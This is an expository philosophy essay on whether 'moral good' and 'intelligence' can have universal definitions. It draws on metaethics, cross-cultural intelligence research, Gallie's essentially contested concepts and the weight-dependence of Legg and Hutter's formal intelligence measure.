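# Can "moral good" have a universal definition? Value disagreement, the parallel with intelligence, and AI evaluation

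## What a universal definition of a value term would be

Moral goodness is the quality people attribute to an action, a person or a state of affairs when they approve of it on moral grounds. Philosophers have asked what it is since antiquity, and no answer has won general agreement. People disagree about abortion, euthanasia and eating meat. Philosophers also disagree about what makes any act right. Utilitarians judge an act by its consequences for everyone's welfare, while Kantians judge it by duties that hold whatever the consequences. Some writers conclude that "good" can have no universal definition, that is, no single account of the word that holds for every competent speaker. The ancient Greek sceptic Sextus Empiricus observed that one person thinks good what another thinks bad, and concluded that "there is nothing by nature good or bad" (quoted at the opening of the Stanford Encyclopedia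 of Philosophy's *Moral Disagreement*, 2021).

People make a similar claim about "intelligence". Calling someone intelligent both describes what they can do and praises them for it (philosophers call such concepts thick), and people who value different abilities disagree about what counts as intelligence. "Good" and "intelligent" are both value terms, meaning that whether a speaker applies them correctly depends partly on judgments about what matters. But "definition" and "universal" can each mean several quite different things.

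### Four kinds of definition

Some definitions report usage. A lexicographer who defines "cool" studies how speakers use the word and writes down enough for someone who doesn't know it to understand them. If the entry omits the sense in which people call a jazz record cool, the lexicographer has made a mistake.

Other definitions stipulate a use. An example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Definitions* (2008) is the invented word "raimex", for a rational, imaginative, experiencing being. Facts about usage cannot refute this definition, because its inventor did not set out to match any existing usage. Raimexes are certainly rational, but only because the word was defined that way, and this does not show whether any raimexes exist.

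Explication lies between reporting and stipulating. Rudolf Carnap, a twentieth-century philosopher of science, used the name for replacing a vague everyday concept with a more exact one made for a stated purpose. Chen (2026), in *On the universal definition of intelligence*, retells Carnap's example. "Fish" once covered more or less anything that lived in the sea, whales and seals included. Zoologists replaced it with a narrower concept that leaves out the mammals and serves science better. Carnap had four criteria for judging a replacement:

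- similarity: it can stand in for the old concept in most cases
- exactness: the rules for its use are precise
- fruitfulness: scientists can state many general laws with it
- simplicity, which matters least

In Carnap's view, we can ask whether an explication is satisfactory, or more satisfactory than another, but asking whether it is right or wrong "makes no good sense".

A real definition states a thing's nature. John Locke pointed out that the name "gold" stands for the idea of a yellow, malleable, fusible body of a certain weight, whereas those qualities depend on the metal's inner constitution. People used the word for millennia without knowing that constitution. Chemists found it by examining gold, and could not have found it by surveying speakers. Similarly, water is H2O, although "water" and "H2O" differ in sense and a competent speaker may never have heard of hydrogen.

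Someone who asks what goodness is could want any of these four things. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry points out the same ambiguity in Socrates' question "What is virtue?", which may be a request for a clearer view of how people use the word or for an account of an ideal that is partly independent of that usage. Evidence that speakers disagree is directly relevant to the first request, but it is much less clear how relevant it is to the second.

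### Three senses of "universal"

A definition of a value term could be universal in any of these ways:

1. Shared meaning: the term means the same thing for everyone who uses it competently.
2. A single correct standard: one standard for applying the term is correct for everyone, whether or not they know it.
3. General acceptance: everyone accepts the standard.

The first two senses can hold while the third fails. Suppose two villagers argue about whether a mushroom is poisonous. Both mean by "poisonous" that it will sicken or kill a person who eats it. One relies on the old kitchen test of whether the mushroom blackens a silver spoon in the pot. The other identifies the species. The spoon test is worthless, since a deadly mushroom can leave silver untarnished. So the villagers share a meaning, and one standard is correct for both, but the villager with the spoon never accepts it. If the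 whole village had trusted the spoon test, a bad standard would have had general acceptance. The example shows only that the three senses don't always hold together. Philosophers dispute whether "good" has a correct standard in the way that "poisonous" does.

People can also mean different things by the same word for reasons unrelated to values. Carnap thought this had happened with "probability". Scholars kept accusing one another of defining it badly, but Carnap argued that they were defining two different concepts, the degree to which evidence confirms a hypothesis and the long-run frequency of an event, and that no broader concept covers both. Chen takes the episode to show that we should first ask which everyday concept a definition is meant to replace.

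According to the current version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Morality*, there is also little reason to expect one definition of "morality" to suit all discussions. In a descriptive sense, the word refers to codes of conduct that a society, a group or an individual accepts. An anthropologist can describe the morality of a warrior caste in this sense without recommending it. In a normative sense, the word refers to a code that all rational people would endorse under specified conditions. Barrett (2026), in *Morality*, an encyclopedia article for cognitive scientists, covers both senses by saying that morality concerns what is, "or is considered to be", right or wrong.

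Even people who share a meaning may share very little else. An older version of the philosophers' entry, *The Definition of Morality* (2002), draws a parallel with the political philosopher John Rawls's distinction between the general concept of justice and detailed conceptions of it. On this model, a definition of morality identifies what rival moral theories are trying to describe. The definition could be universal in meaning even if the argument over standards never ended.

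Chen's title uses "universal" in another sense, for a definition of intelligence that fits both humans and machines. This sense concerns the range of things being judged and leaves open whether everyone who judges them shares the definition.

### Socially contingent concepts

Writers who doubt that moral terms have universal definitions often add that moral concepts are products of society. In *What is social construction?* (*Times Literary Supplement*, 2001), the philosopher Paul Boghossian explains that to call something socially constructed is to say that it could not have existed unless people had built it, and that they need not have built it, at least not in its present form. A society with different needs, values or interests might have built something else.

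This can be a claim about a concept or about the facts that people use the concept to describe. With money, both depend on agreement. A banknote is money because people accept it as payment and expect others to do the same. If everyone permanently stopped accepting it, the paper would still exist but would no longer be money.

Temperature is different, because convention settles which number to write down but not which of two pots is hotter. The Celsius scale puts the freezing and boiling points of water, at sea-level pressure, at 0 and 100, and the Fahrenheit scale puts them at 32 and 212. Nothing in nature makes either scale the correct one, and a formula (F = 9C/5 + 32) converts one to the other. Water already boiled at a lower temperature on a mountain than at the shore before anyone had built a thermometer.

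A concept can therefore have a local history, as the measured concept of temperature has in early modern Europe, while the claims people make with it are true or false everywhere. Moral concepts also have histories, but these don't settle whether moral facts, if there are any, depend on agreement as money does. The philosopher J. L. Mackie, who denied that there are moral facts, suggested that people approve of monogamy because they live monogamously, and not the other way round. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on disagreement points out that this explanation is consistent both with there being moral facts and with there being none.

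### Four views of moral claims

Metaethics is the branch of philosophy that studies what moral claims are and whether anything makes them true. Its main positions are easiest to tell apart when applied to a single case, in which Jane thinks that eating meat is wrong and Eric denies it.

- Moral realism, in the sense the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on disagreement gives it, is the view that there are moral truths independent of what anyone thinks or practises, so either Jane or Eric is mistaken. Sayre-McCord (2013), in *Realism, Moral*, defines it more broadly, as the view that moral claims purport to report facts and that some of them are true, which lets some relativists count as realists.
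- Moral relativism, in the formulation of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Relativism* (2004), is the view that moral judgments are true or justified only relative to the traditions, convictions or practices of a group (other versions make the standard that of a speaker or an assessor). If Jane and Eric come from different societies, both may be right.
- Non-cognitivism is the view that moral judgments are attitudes or commands, not beliefs that could be true or false. Jane and Eric clash as two desires clash when the world cannot satisfy both.
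- Error theory agrees with realism that moral claims purport to report facts, but holds that there are no such facts. Jane's belief is false, and so is every other belief that something is morally wrong, or morally good.

These positions differ over which kind of universality "good" could have. The realist Richard Boyd holds that there is "a single objective property which we're all talking about" when we call things morally good, so the word has both a shared meaning and a correct standard. An error theorist can accept the shared meaning but deny that any standard is correct. Some relativists think that the content of "this is wrong" changes with the speaker, as it does with "I am tired", while others think that everyone asserts the same thing but its truth depends on the standard. A non-cognitivist can say that "good" has the same function for everyone, expressing approval, without supposing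 that it refers to a property. None of the four views requires people to actually agree about what is good.

### Radical disagreement

Suppose Jane and Eric also argue about capital punishment. Eric supports it because he believes executions deter murder, and Jane opposes it because she believes they don't. If they disagree only about the policy's effects, good enough evidence would end the argument. Moral disputes often arise from factual disagreements like this one, and such disputes pose no special problem for realists. People have also disagreed about the shape of the Earth and the causes of illness, and as Sayre-McCord remarks, that is no reason to think there were no facts about these things.

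Now suppose Jane and Eric accept the same figures for how many murders executions prevent and how often courts condemn an innocent person. They may still disagree, because Eric now argues that a murderer deserves to die, while Jane argues that the state must never kill a prisoner, whatever the crime. More data on deterrence will not change either of their minds.

Jane and Eric might still be able to resolve their disagreement. Eric may be angry about a recent crime, and Jane may never have tried to square her principle with what she thinks about war. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry lists self-interest, prejudice, lack of imagination and too little systematic reflection among the influences that could distort a moral view. A radical moral disagreement is one that would persist even among people who were fully informed, unbiased and reasoning well.

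Actual disputes mix these elements. A person's position on the death penalty can rest both on a factual question, how often courts convict innocent people, and on a moral one, how much risk of executing an innocent person a society may accept. This is one reason winning the factual argument so often changes nobody's mind. The test is also hypothetical, since nobody has watched people argue under ideal conditions. Calling a dispute radical is therefore an inference about how it would go under those conditions.

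### The argument against universal definitions

The full argument that a value term can have no universal definition has five steps, but people usually shorten it to three: applying the term requires values, values differ persistently, and so no universal definition is possible.

1. To apply the term, a speaker must rely on values, that is, on judgments about what matters or is desirable.
2. People's values differ, and the differences persist.
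3. So people apply the term by different standards, and will go on doing so.
4. If people persistently apply a term by different standards, no single account of it holds for all competent speakers.
5. So the term can have no universal definition.

Parts of this argument appear in published work. *Making Intelligence* (Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li, 2022) supports step 1, arguing that ethical values and interests play a central role in determining what counts as "intelligence". *Unsocial Intelligence* (Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart, 2024) adds a version of step 2, that there is no consensus on the definition of intelligence because values conflict. It treats this conflict as legitimate disagreement and does not infer that a definition is impossible. *Metaethical Perspectives on 'Benchmarking' AI Ethics* (LaCroix and Luccioni, 2022) does argue for an impossibility, but of measuring whether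 an AI system's decisions are morally correct, because a test would need true answers to compare them with and it is disputed whether there are any moral truths.

The argument depends mainly on steps 1, 2 and 4, which can be examined separately. Step 1 depends on where values enter a concept, which may differ between "good" and "intelligent". Step 2 depends partly on the empirical question of how much people disagree and how much of that disagreement is radical. The support that step 4 needs depends on the sense of "universal". If the word means general acceptance, the step needs no further support, since people who keep to different standards do not all accept the same one. If it means shared meaning, the step needs the further premise that people who apply a word differently mean different things by it. If it means a single correct standard, the step needs the premise that where disagreement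 persists, nobody's standard is correct for everyone.

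## How values enter the concepts of intelligence and moral goodness

The argument against universal definitions begins with the claim that a speaker must rely on values to apply a value term. This is plausible for both "intelligent" and "good", but the two words depend on values in different ways, so a conclusion about one may not apply to the other.

### Thick and thin concepts

If a friend tells you that her neighbour did something courageous, you can infer that she admires the neighbour and that the neighbour faced some danger or pain. If she says only that the neighbour did something good, you learn that she approves but almost nothing about what happened. The neighbour may have returned a wallet, kept a secret or broken a promise. "Courageous" is a thick concept, which both describes and evaluates, whereas "good" is a thin concept, which evaluates with little or no fixed description.

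Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li give "open-minded" and "health" as further examples of thick concepts. Calling a colleague open-minded describes how she tends to respond to new evidence and also praises that response as a proper way to form beliefs. The World Health Organization defines health as complete physical, mental and social well-being. A doctor could not apply that definition using blood tests alone, because someone has to judge which conditions count as well-being.

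"Intelligent" is thick in the same way when it means a quality that one person can have more of than another. The word can also mark a difference in kind, as when people ask whether there is intelligent life on other planets. Arguments about measuring and ranking intelligence concern the first use.

### Which abilities count

Anyone who wants to measure intelligence has to decide which abilities belong to it, such as recalling strings of digits, calming frightened animals or haggling. Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li, following the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson, argue that this decision depends partly on ethical values. They use "ethical" broadly, for any judgment about what is worth doing or bringing about. They think this reliance on values is why definitions of intelligence vary between cultures and among experts.

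Some psychologists try to avoid the problem by replacing the everyday concept with a technical one, usually the general factor, or *g*, which dates to Charles Spearman's work in 1904. People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others. Factor analysis, a statistical method, finds a few hidden variables that could account for such correlations. *Individual Differences in Attention and Intelligence* reports that one such variable, *g*, typically accounts for 40–60 per cent of the variation in mental test scores. The psychologist Russell Warne argues in RIOT IQ's *Is intelligence just a Western concept?* that *g* is largely independent of anyone's definition of intelligent behaviour because it comes from statistics and not from words.

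Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li reply that *g* covers only the most general of the three levels in a popular classification of mental abilities. Below it are families of tasks, such as those that draw on working memory, and below those are single tasks, such as repeating a string of digits. The question of boundaries comes up again with the families, because researchers disagree about how many there are and what belongs in each, and their answers vary with the tests they give.

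They also argue that boundaries depend on what people want a test for. Alfred Binet and Théodore Simon developed the first IQ test in 1905 to identify pupils with learning difficulties. British schools later used intelligence tests to sort children into longer, more academic courses or shorter, less academic ones. Doctors use cognitive tests to help detect dementia. A good dementia test doesn't need to cover the abilities that matter for choosing a school.

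This is a strong case that values help determine which abilities count as intelligence. It doesn't show that values also determine the facts about those abilities. If a psychologist decides that memory for digits counts, that decision doesn't change how many digits a particular child can repeat. The argument also leaves open the possibility that some definitions of intelligence are better than others, at least for a given purpose.

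In *The Problem with Intelligence*, Cave (2020) finds that people have often used the concept of intelligence to justify hierarchies. Aristotle argued that people who possess reason should rule and that a person who lacks it "is a slave by nature". For most of the next two thousand years, European rulers appealed more to divine or inherited right, and Christians valued piety above mental ability. Ranking people by intelligence became politically useful again from the seventeenth century, when republicans wanted an alternative to hereditary rule and colonial powers wanted a justification for conquest.

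Intelligence testing developed in this setting. Francis Galton, who invented the term "eugenics", believed that poor people were poor because they were intellectually inferior. Lewis Terman, who published an American version of Binet's test in 1916, predicted that testing would reveal "enormously significant racial differences". Carl Brigham ranked races by intelligence in 1923, using data from a programme that had tested 1.75 million US Army recruits, and later admitted that his analysis of inherited racial differences was baseless. Cave adds that this history "does not impugn the entire psychometric enterprise". People can misuse a sound measure or build one for bad reasons. But the history makes it hard to believe that choosing which abilities to prize was ever purely technical.

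### What communities call intelligent

If values help determine which abilities count as intelligence, communities with different values should select somewhat different abilities. *Towards a Model of Valued Human Cognitive Abilities* (Oppong, 2020) reviews evidence from across Africa and reports that African languages have no exact equivalent of "intelligence". The nearest words in Akan, the most widely spoken Ghanaian language, are *nimdeɛ* (knowledge) and *nyansa* (wisdom). *Nyansa* includes both solving the practical problems of life and reflecting on its principles. The review also cites research by Robert Serpell in Zambia and Elena Grigorenko in Kenya, where people counted social responsibility as part of intelligence.

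For *Global minds* (Elansary, Aleghfeli and colleagues, 2026), local researchers interviewed 131 caregivers of children under three in Brazil, Ghana, Guatemala, Hong Kong and Lebanon about what it means to be a smart child. Caregivers in all five places mentioned learning to communicate. Those in Guatemala, Hong Kong and Lebanon mentioned quick learning and good memory, while those in Brazil and Ghana mentioned children looking after themselves. A sense of responsibility was a theme only in Ghana, where one mother spoke of a girl who can wash dirty bowls and sweep the compound. In *Perspectives on early childhood development in China*, answers to a similar question about children up to six were most often about emotional intelligence.

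These interviews are limited evidence about a concept. Elansary and colleagues used convenience samples, conducted the interviews in 2016 and 2017, and asked only about very young children. They had to translate "smart" into each local language, so some of the variation in answers may come from differences in meaning between the closest available words. The answers also overlap a good deal, especially on communication.

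In rural Kenya, Robert Sternberg and his colleagues tested children on their knowledge of herbal medicines for parasitic illnesses. *Integrating Diverse Points of View on Intelligence* explains that this knowledge mattered because families could not afford Western drugs, and the illnesses kept children out of school, made it hard for them to concentrate and sometimes killed them. Children who did better on the herbal test tended to do worse on conventional intelligence tests. *The Search for the Elusive Basic Processes Underlying Human Intelligence* treats this result as a sign that what is intelligent differs from place to place.

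That reading depends on defining intelligence as the ability to adapt to one's environment. Someone who defines it as reasoning ability can accept the same correlation but explain it differently, perhaps by suggesting that the children who knew most about herbs had spent less time on schoolwork.

The main evidence on the other side comes from *Spearman's g found in 31 non-Western nations* (2019), by Warne and his student Cassidy Burningham. They collected existing test data from 97 samples, covering 52,340 people in non-Western, non-industrialized countries, and ran a factor analysis on each sample. In 71 samples, a single factor emerged at once. In 23 of the other 26, several factors emerged, but they were correlated closely enough for a second factor analysis to yield one general factor. The first factor explained an average of 45.9 per cent of the variation in scores, about as much as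 in Western samples. *A Demonstration of The Positive Manifold of Cognitive Test Inter-correlations* found the same pattern among 217 adults in Ecuador who took 11 tests. All 55 correlations between pairs of tests were positive.

The pattern is robust, but its meaning is less certain. Fradera (2018) notes in *New cross-cultural analysis suggests that "general intelligence" is a human universal* that finding one general factor in every dataset doesn't prove it is the same factor each time, although that is an obvious explanation. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues recount a more basic criticism, that factor analysis cannot by itself distinguish a common cause from other causal structures that would produce the same correlations. So a researcher can treat *g* as a summary of test scores, much as a price index summarizes prices without causing them.

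The choice of tests also limits what a general factor can show. Warne and Burningham's datasets contained mostly standard intelligence measures, with some tests designed for local conditions. If a set of tests doesn't measure responsibility, its general factor cannot show whether responsible children also have better memories.

So the two kinds of evidence conflict less than they first appear to. The interviews show which qualities people praise as intelligence, while the factor analyses show how scores on certain tests vary together. People in a Ghanaian town can call a helpful child smart while one factor runs through the test scores of the town's children. Neither finding settles whether "intelligence" should mean the praised qualities or the common factor. Fradera reports that Warne and Burningham doubt whether people worldwide will ever agree on what the word means.

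### One intelligence or many

Researchers who accept the same data can therefore still disagree about what intelligence is. *Realist and Pluralist Conceptions of Intelligence and Their Implications on AI Research* (Oldenburg, Dhar and Søgaard, 2025) describes two poles of this disagreement. Realists hold that intelligence is the same computational process in every system, that scientists can discover this process, and that they can rank people, animals and machines by how closely they approximate it. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter's formal measure, which adds up an agent's success across many environments, is realist. Pluralists deny all three claims. They hold that there are many kinds of intelligent process, each tied to the setting in which it developed, and no common scale.

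Desert ants illustrate the dispute. An ant crossing featureless ground computes its route home from the distances and directions it has travelled. In a forest, that method would do badly, and an animal that navigates by landmarks would do better. A realist says that both animals are solving the same problem, planning a path, by different means. A pluralist replies that the two animals face different problems, and that "planning a path" is a description human observers impose afterwards.

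The same split appears in AI research. When a larger language model does better on many tests at once, realists tend to see progress towards general intelligence, while pluralists see better performance on those particular tests.

Oldenburg and colleagues also set out an objection to pluralism. If intelligence is whatever cognitive strategy succeeds in its own environment, then every species that has survived is intelligent, and they write that "A concept that applies to everything explains nothing". They suggest that a pluralist would do better to ask about other properties, such as how dangerous a system is to other agents or how efficiently it works in its setting.

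The objection is decisive against a pluralist who counts every successful strategy as intelligent, but pluralists don't have to go that far. A psychologist who refuses to combine scores for memory, vocabulary and spatial reasoning can still say that one person has a much better memory than another, but not who is more intelligent overall. One intermediate position is to believe that a single process underlies intelligence but test each ability separately, because nobody yet has a workable universal measure.

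The debate between realists and pluralists about intelligence is a poor model for the debate between moral realists and moral relativists, because "realism" means something different in each. Intelligence realism, as Oldenburg and colleagues define it, is the view that intelligence is real and is one thing. A moral realist, by contrast, can believe in several independent moral goods. Similarly, an intelligence pluralist can believe that the facts about ants do not depend on anyone's point of view.

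### Essentially contested concepts

When people disagree about a word, pluralists divide its subject into parts. In *Essentially Contested Concepts* (1956), the philosopher W. B. Gallie gave a reason not to do this with some disputed words. He imagined a game something like skittles, with no points or referees, in which the team that plays best is the champion. One team bowls for speed and another for direction. Each team's supporters call it "the champions" and try to convert everyone else. The teams are all competing for the same title, even though there is no agreed way to award it.

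Gallie thought that art, democracy, social justice and "a Christian life" are concepts of this kind. People dispute their proper use endlessly, yet support their positions with respectable arguments and evidence. He gave five conditions that define such a concept, and two more to distinguish it from a word that people merely use for different ideas they have confused. The table applies all seven to intelligence and moral goodness.

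| Gallie's condition | Intelligence | Moral goodness |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The concept credits a valued achievement | Yes in everyday use, though it often credits a capacity | Yes |
| 2. The achievement has several parts, though people value it as a whole | Yes: memory, reasoning, vocabulary and more | Yes for a good person or life; less clear for goodness itself |
| 3. People can reasonably rank the parts in different orders | Yes: quickness or responsibility may come first | Yes: welfare, duty or character may come first |
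| 4. New circumstances can change what counts, in ways nobody can predict | Yes: the skills people need vary with time and place | Plausibly |
| 5. Users know that others contest their use, and have some grasp of the rival criteria | Yes among psychologists and their critics; less so among parents | Often in public debate; less so where everyone agrees |
| 6. All sides derive their use from an exemplar whose authority they accept | Doubtful | Doubtful |
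| 7. Competition between the uses plausibly develops the exemplar's achievement as well as possible | Unclear | Unclear |

The sixth condition is the hardest for intelligence and moral goodness to meet. In Gallie's game, every team has learned from an earlier team, or a line of teams, whose play they all accept as the model, though one team imitates its speed and another its direction. Psychologists might treat the tradition of testing that began with Binet as their exemplar, but a mother in Ghana who praises a helpful child is not drawing on that tradition. Gallie notes that moralists like to cite saintly people and acts of self-sacrifice as cases of goodness on which everyone agrees. But agreement about a few cases does not amount to a common model, and different traditions revere different people.

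Gallie relaxed this condition for art, where he allowed several independent traditions, and for democracy, where he allowed a number of "historically independent but sufficiently similar traditions". If we relax it that much, intelligence and goodness may both qualify. But the exemplar was supposed to show that the rival sides are arguing about the same concept, and a loose family of traditions is much weaker evidence of that.

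The seventh condition raises a different difficulty for moral goodness. We need a standard of improvement to say that centuries of argument have improved people's grasp of it, and people are arguing about that very standard. For intelligence, the difficulty is the one Gallie warned about, that a contest over a concept can do too much social harm. Cave's history of racial ranking shows how much harm the contest over intelligence has done.

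Gallie didn't say outright whether "good" is essentially contested. He observed that the central concepts of ethics seem, in everyday use, to have a single description that everyone acknowledges. But he also pointed to phrases such as "a good husband". One speaker might call a man a good husband, and another might agree that he was faithful, sober and hard-working, but then add "BUT ...".

The main objection to Gallie's idea is that a dispute can last a long time without being essential to the concept. The participants may be ignorant or stubborn, or may be using one word for two things. In 1979, Barry Clarke distinguished between calling a concept "contested", which means that people dispute it, and calling it "contestable", which means that the dispute arises from something in the concept itself. People often ignore the difference. When the legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron searched a legal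 database for a 2002 article, he found writers applying Gallie's label to bankruptcy, boycotts and motherhood. Many people now use the label to mean little more than "very hotly contested".

Gallie anticipated part of this objection, namely that the speed team and the direction team simply have different aims and quarrel only because they share a word. He answered that they also share an exemplar. He also argued that a dispute can be rational even if it never ends. If a brilliant performance by the speed team wins over a wavering supporter of a rival team, she may have good reason to switch, given what she already valued in the game. More committed supporters can admit that the performance was impressive without changing sides.

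This is a good defence of the claim that endless disputes can be reasonable, but it gives no reason to think that a particular dispute must be endless. The contest in the game never ends because Gallie left out the points and the referees. Moral realists and their opponents disagree about whether moral argument also lacks any method for identifying a correct standard, and Gallie's conditions cannot settle that disagreement. Even a concept that met all seven conditions would be universal in one sense. Its users would share a meaning, since they would be competing for the same title, although they would never all accept one standard.

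### Where the analogy breaks down

The descriptive content of "intelligent" limits how far people can disagree about it. Caregivers in five places gave different lists of what counts as intelligent, but every list included communication and none included hair colour. If someone called a boulder intelligent because it was heavy, we would conclude that they hadn't learned the word. The limits on "good" are much looser. A utilitarian can call a lie good and a Kantian can call the same lie wrong, even though both know what "good" means.

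A psychologist can set aside the praise in "intelligent" and still have something to define, such as a list of abilities or a pattern of test scores. An explication of intelligence can therefore drop the word's evaluative side and still fit much of how the word is used. Hardly anything is left of "good" without the evaluation, so an explication of moral goodness that dropped it would be about something else.

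Researchers can also check how well intelligence scores predict outcomes. *Non-g Factors Predict Educational and Occupational Criteria* describes *g* as one of the best predictors of performance at school and work, and reports that the tests most closely correlated with *g* generally predict it best. *Does IQ Really Predict Job Performance?* questions the evidence that IQ predicts performance at work. In Utah Valley University's *UVU psychology research determines universality of intelligence*, Warne leaves it to future research whether scores predict the same life outcomes in non-Western cultures. More data could help answer both questions.

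Values still affect which predictions researchers look for. The psychologist Arthur Jensen held that an IQ test is valid if it improves prediction in a "larger, more important sphere of activity", and someone has to decide which activities are important. But once they have chosen school grades, researchers can check the test's predictions against the grades. Claims about moral goodness have no equally neutral check. Economists could measure whether a rule against lying makes people happier, but only people who already think happiness is what matters would take the result as showing that the rule is good.

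Calling someone intelligent praises them, and a test's success at predicting outcomes doesn't justify that praise either. A correlation between test scores and income supports using the test to predict income, but it doesn't give anyone a reason to admire people with high scores. Gallie similarly argued that calling a man wise does in a sense predict his behaviour, but that we don't call him wise because his behaviour is predictable.

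People can also call someone intelligent without approving of the person or the intelligence. A detective may call a fraudster highly intelligent and wish she were less so. In *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?*, Klotz (2026) asks whether general intelligence is valuable at all over evolutionary time. Horseshoe crabs have survived for over 450 million years without it, while *Homo sapiens* has existed for about 300,000 years and already faces dangers of its own making. Klotz distinguishes the survival value of intelligence from its usefulness and its moral value, and a reader can accept that distinction while rejecting his doubts. Whether intelligence is good is therefore an open question in a way that whether moral goodness is morally good is not.

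Finally, moral claims are meant to apply even to people who reject them. A fisherman with no interest in number puzzles makes no mistake by ignoring them, even if he would score badly on an intelligence test, but a slave trader doesn't escape moral criticism by having no interest in his captives' welfare. Immanuel Kant called such demands categorical, meaning that they apply to people regardless of what they want. Error theorists and many relativists deny that any moral demand has this authority over everyone.

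Because of this feature, splitting the word into separate senses works less well for "good" than for "intelligent". Psychologists can report memory, vocabulary and social responsibility separately, and parents in Ghana and Hong Kong can care about different scores. Two doctors might likewise agree to use "good" in two labelled senses, but if a dying patient asks them for a lethal injection, they must still either give it or refuse.

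## How a formal definition of intelligence depends on its weights

Parents and psychologists argue about intelligence mostly in vague words such as "smart", but some computer scientists have defined it by a formula that would give any person, animal or machine an exact score. Such a formula has to combine success at many tasks into one number, so somebody has to choose weights that set how much each task counts.

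### Legg and Hutter's measure

*Universal Intelligence*, by Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter (2007), gives the most general formula of this kind. It reviews psychologists' definitions and draws from them the idea that intelligence is the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. An agent is anything that acts, and an environment is whatever it acts in, such as a maze or a card game. In each round, the environment sends the agent an observation and a reward, and the agent replies with an action. In one example, a player guesses how many heads two tossed coins will show and earns a reward for each correct guess. With fair coins, the best guess is always one head, but an intelligent player would notice if the coins were biased and change strategy.

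Their formula adds up an agent's results across every environment:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every μ in E

- π (pi) is the agent, treated as a rule for choosing the next action from everything that has happened so far.
- μ (mu) is one environment. It includes a goal, because it determines which actions earn rewards.
- E is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and that never pay out a total reward of more than 1.
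- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect to earn in that environment.
- K(μ) is the environment's description length (or Kolmogorov complexity), the number of bits in the shortest program that produces it.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the environment's weight. Each extra bit of description halves it, so a 3-bit environment has a weight of 1/8 and a 10-bit environment a weight of 1/1,024.
- Υ (upsilon) is the agent's score, which Legg and Hutter call its universal intelligence.

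Legg and Hutter could not weight all environments equally, because there are infinitely many of them. They gave simple environments more weight and justified this with Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. For example, people who see the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 expect the next number to be 10. The polynomial 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also fits those four numbers, but it gives 58 next. Legg and Hutter wanted a measure that would, on average, reward agents for expecting 10.

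The measure ranks simple agents much as one would hope. An agent that acts at random scores low, and one that keeps a table of which actions have paid off scores higher. Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, scores below the table-keeper because it can only play chess, and the rules of chess take many bits to describe. Every agent has an exact score, but nobody can calculate it because no algorithm can find the shortest program in every case.

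### Two agents and two environments

The effect of weights is easiest to see with only two environments. Suppose agent A can expect a reward of 0.9 in the first and 0.2 in the second, while agent B can expect 0.3 and 0.7.

| Weights (first, second) | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7, 0.3 | 0.63 + 0.06 = 0.69 | 0.21 + 0.21 = 0.42 |
| 0.3, 0.7 | 0.27 + 0.14 = 0.41 | 0.09 + 0.49 = 0.58 |

A wins with one pair of weights and B wins with the other, so two people using opposite weights could rank the agents in opposite orders without either being wrong about what the agents can do. A wins whenever the first environment has more than 5/11 (about 45 per cent) of the weight.

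If A did better than B in both environments, it would rank higher whatever the weights. But no agent does better than another in every environment that a computer could simulate. Leike and Hutter (2015) proved in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that whenever one agent does better than another in some environment, it does worse in some other environment. They construct the second environment to match the first up to a point where the two agents act differently. From then on, it gives full reward to the agent that did worse in the first environment and none to the other. So whenever Legg and Hutter's measure ranks one agent above another, the ranking depends on the weights.

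### The reference machine

In Legg and Hutter's definition, description length determines all the weights. But a description is a program, and its length depends on the machine that runs it. This reference machine is an idealized computer that can run any program (computer scientists call it a universal Turing machine). Choosing one is much like choosing a programming language. A program for the rules of chess is fairly long in most languages, but it would be one letter long in a language with a one-letter command for chess. If we measured description length in that language, chess would have a large weight and Deep Blue could score very well.

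The choice of machine can greatly change the weights, though people usually point out that it hardly affects description length. If a 10-bit program makes machine A imitate machine B, then switching from B to A lengthens any description by at most 10 bits, which is negligible for a string that takes a million bits to describe. But the weights are powers of 2, so a 10-bit difference can change an environment's weight by a factor of 1,024. If each machine needs 10 bits to imitate the other, the ratio between two environments' weights can change by a factor of about a million.

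Legg and Hutter wanted "a single definition of machine intelligence, not a range of definitions", so they rejected one way of discounting future rewards because it required someone to pick a discount rate. They wrote that their measure "does not depend on any subjective criteria", but conceded that agents' relative intelligence can change with the reference machine.

Leike and Hutter later showed how drastic the change can be, using a slightly different version of the measure. In one possible environment, an agent that goes left on its first move gets full reward for ever, whatever it does later, and an agent that goes right gets none. With a suitable reference machine, this environment has 99.9 per cent of the total weight. Any agent that starts by going left then scores more than 0.999, and any agent that starts by going right scores less than 0.001, however capable it is in other environments.

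For any agent that a computer can run, even one that does nothing, a similar construction gives a reference machine on which the agent scores as close as you like to the maximum. AIXI, the theoretical agent that gets the highest possible score on its own reference machine, can score almost 0 on another machine where other agents score almost 1. If only a fixed number of steps count toward the score, there is a machine on which all agents tie, because it scrambles their actions with a hidden random key so that no sequence of actions does better on average than any other. Leike and Hutter concluded that intelligence in this sense is "entirely subjective".

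### Are some reference machines more natural?

An obvious defence is that these machines are contrived and a sensible choice would avoid the problem. Leike and Hutter agree that the machines in their proofs are unnatural. For example, the machine on which all agents tie has no short programs, and the tie can break if the agents live longer than the proof assumes. Legg and Hutter suggested allowing only simple reference machines, perhaps by limiting how many states and symbols they have. They expected that switching between simple machines would make little difference for highly intelligent agents.

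This defence deals well with the agent that does nothing, but is much weaker when two agents are closely matched. In the two-agent example, suppose the first environment's shortest program is one bit shorter than the second's on one machine and one bit longer on another. Two ordinary machines could easily differ by this much. On the first machine, the weights are two-thirds and one-third, and A wins 0.67 to 0.43. On the second, the weights are reversed, and B wins 0.57 to 0.43.

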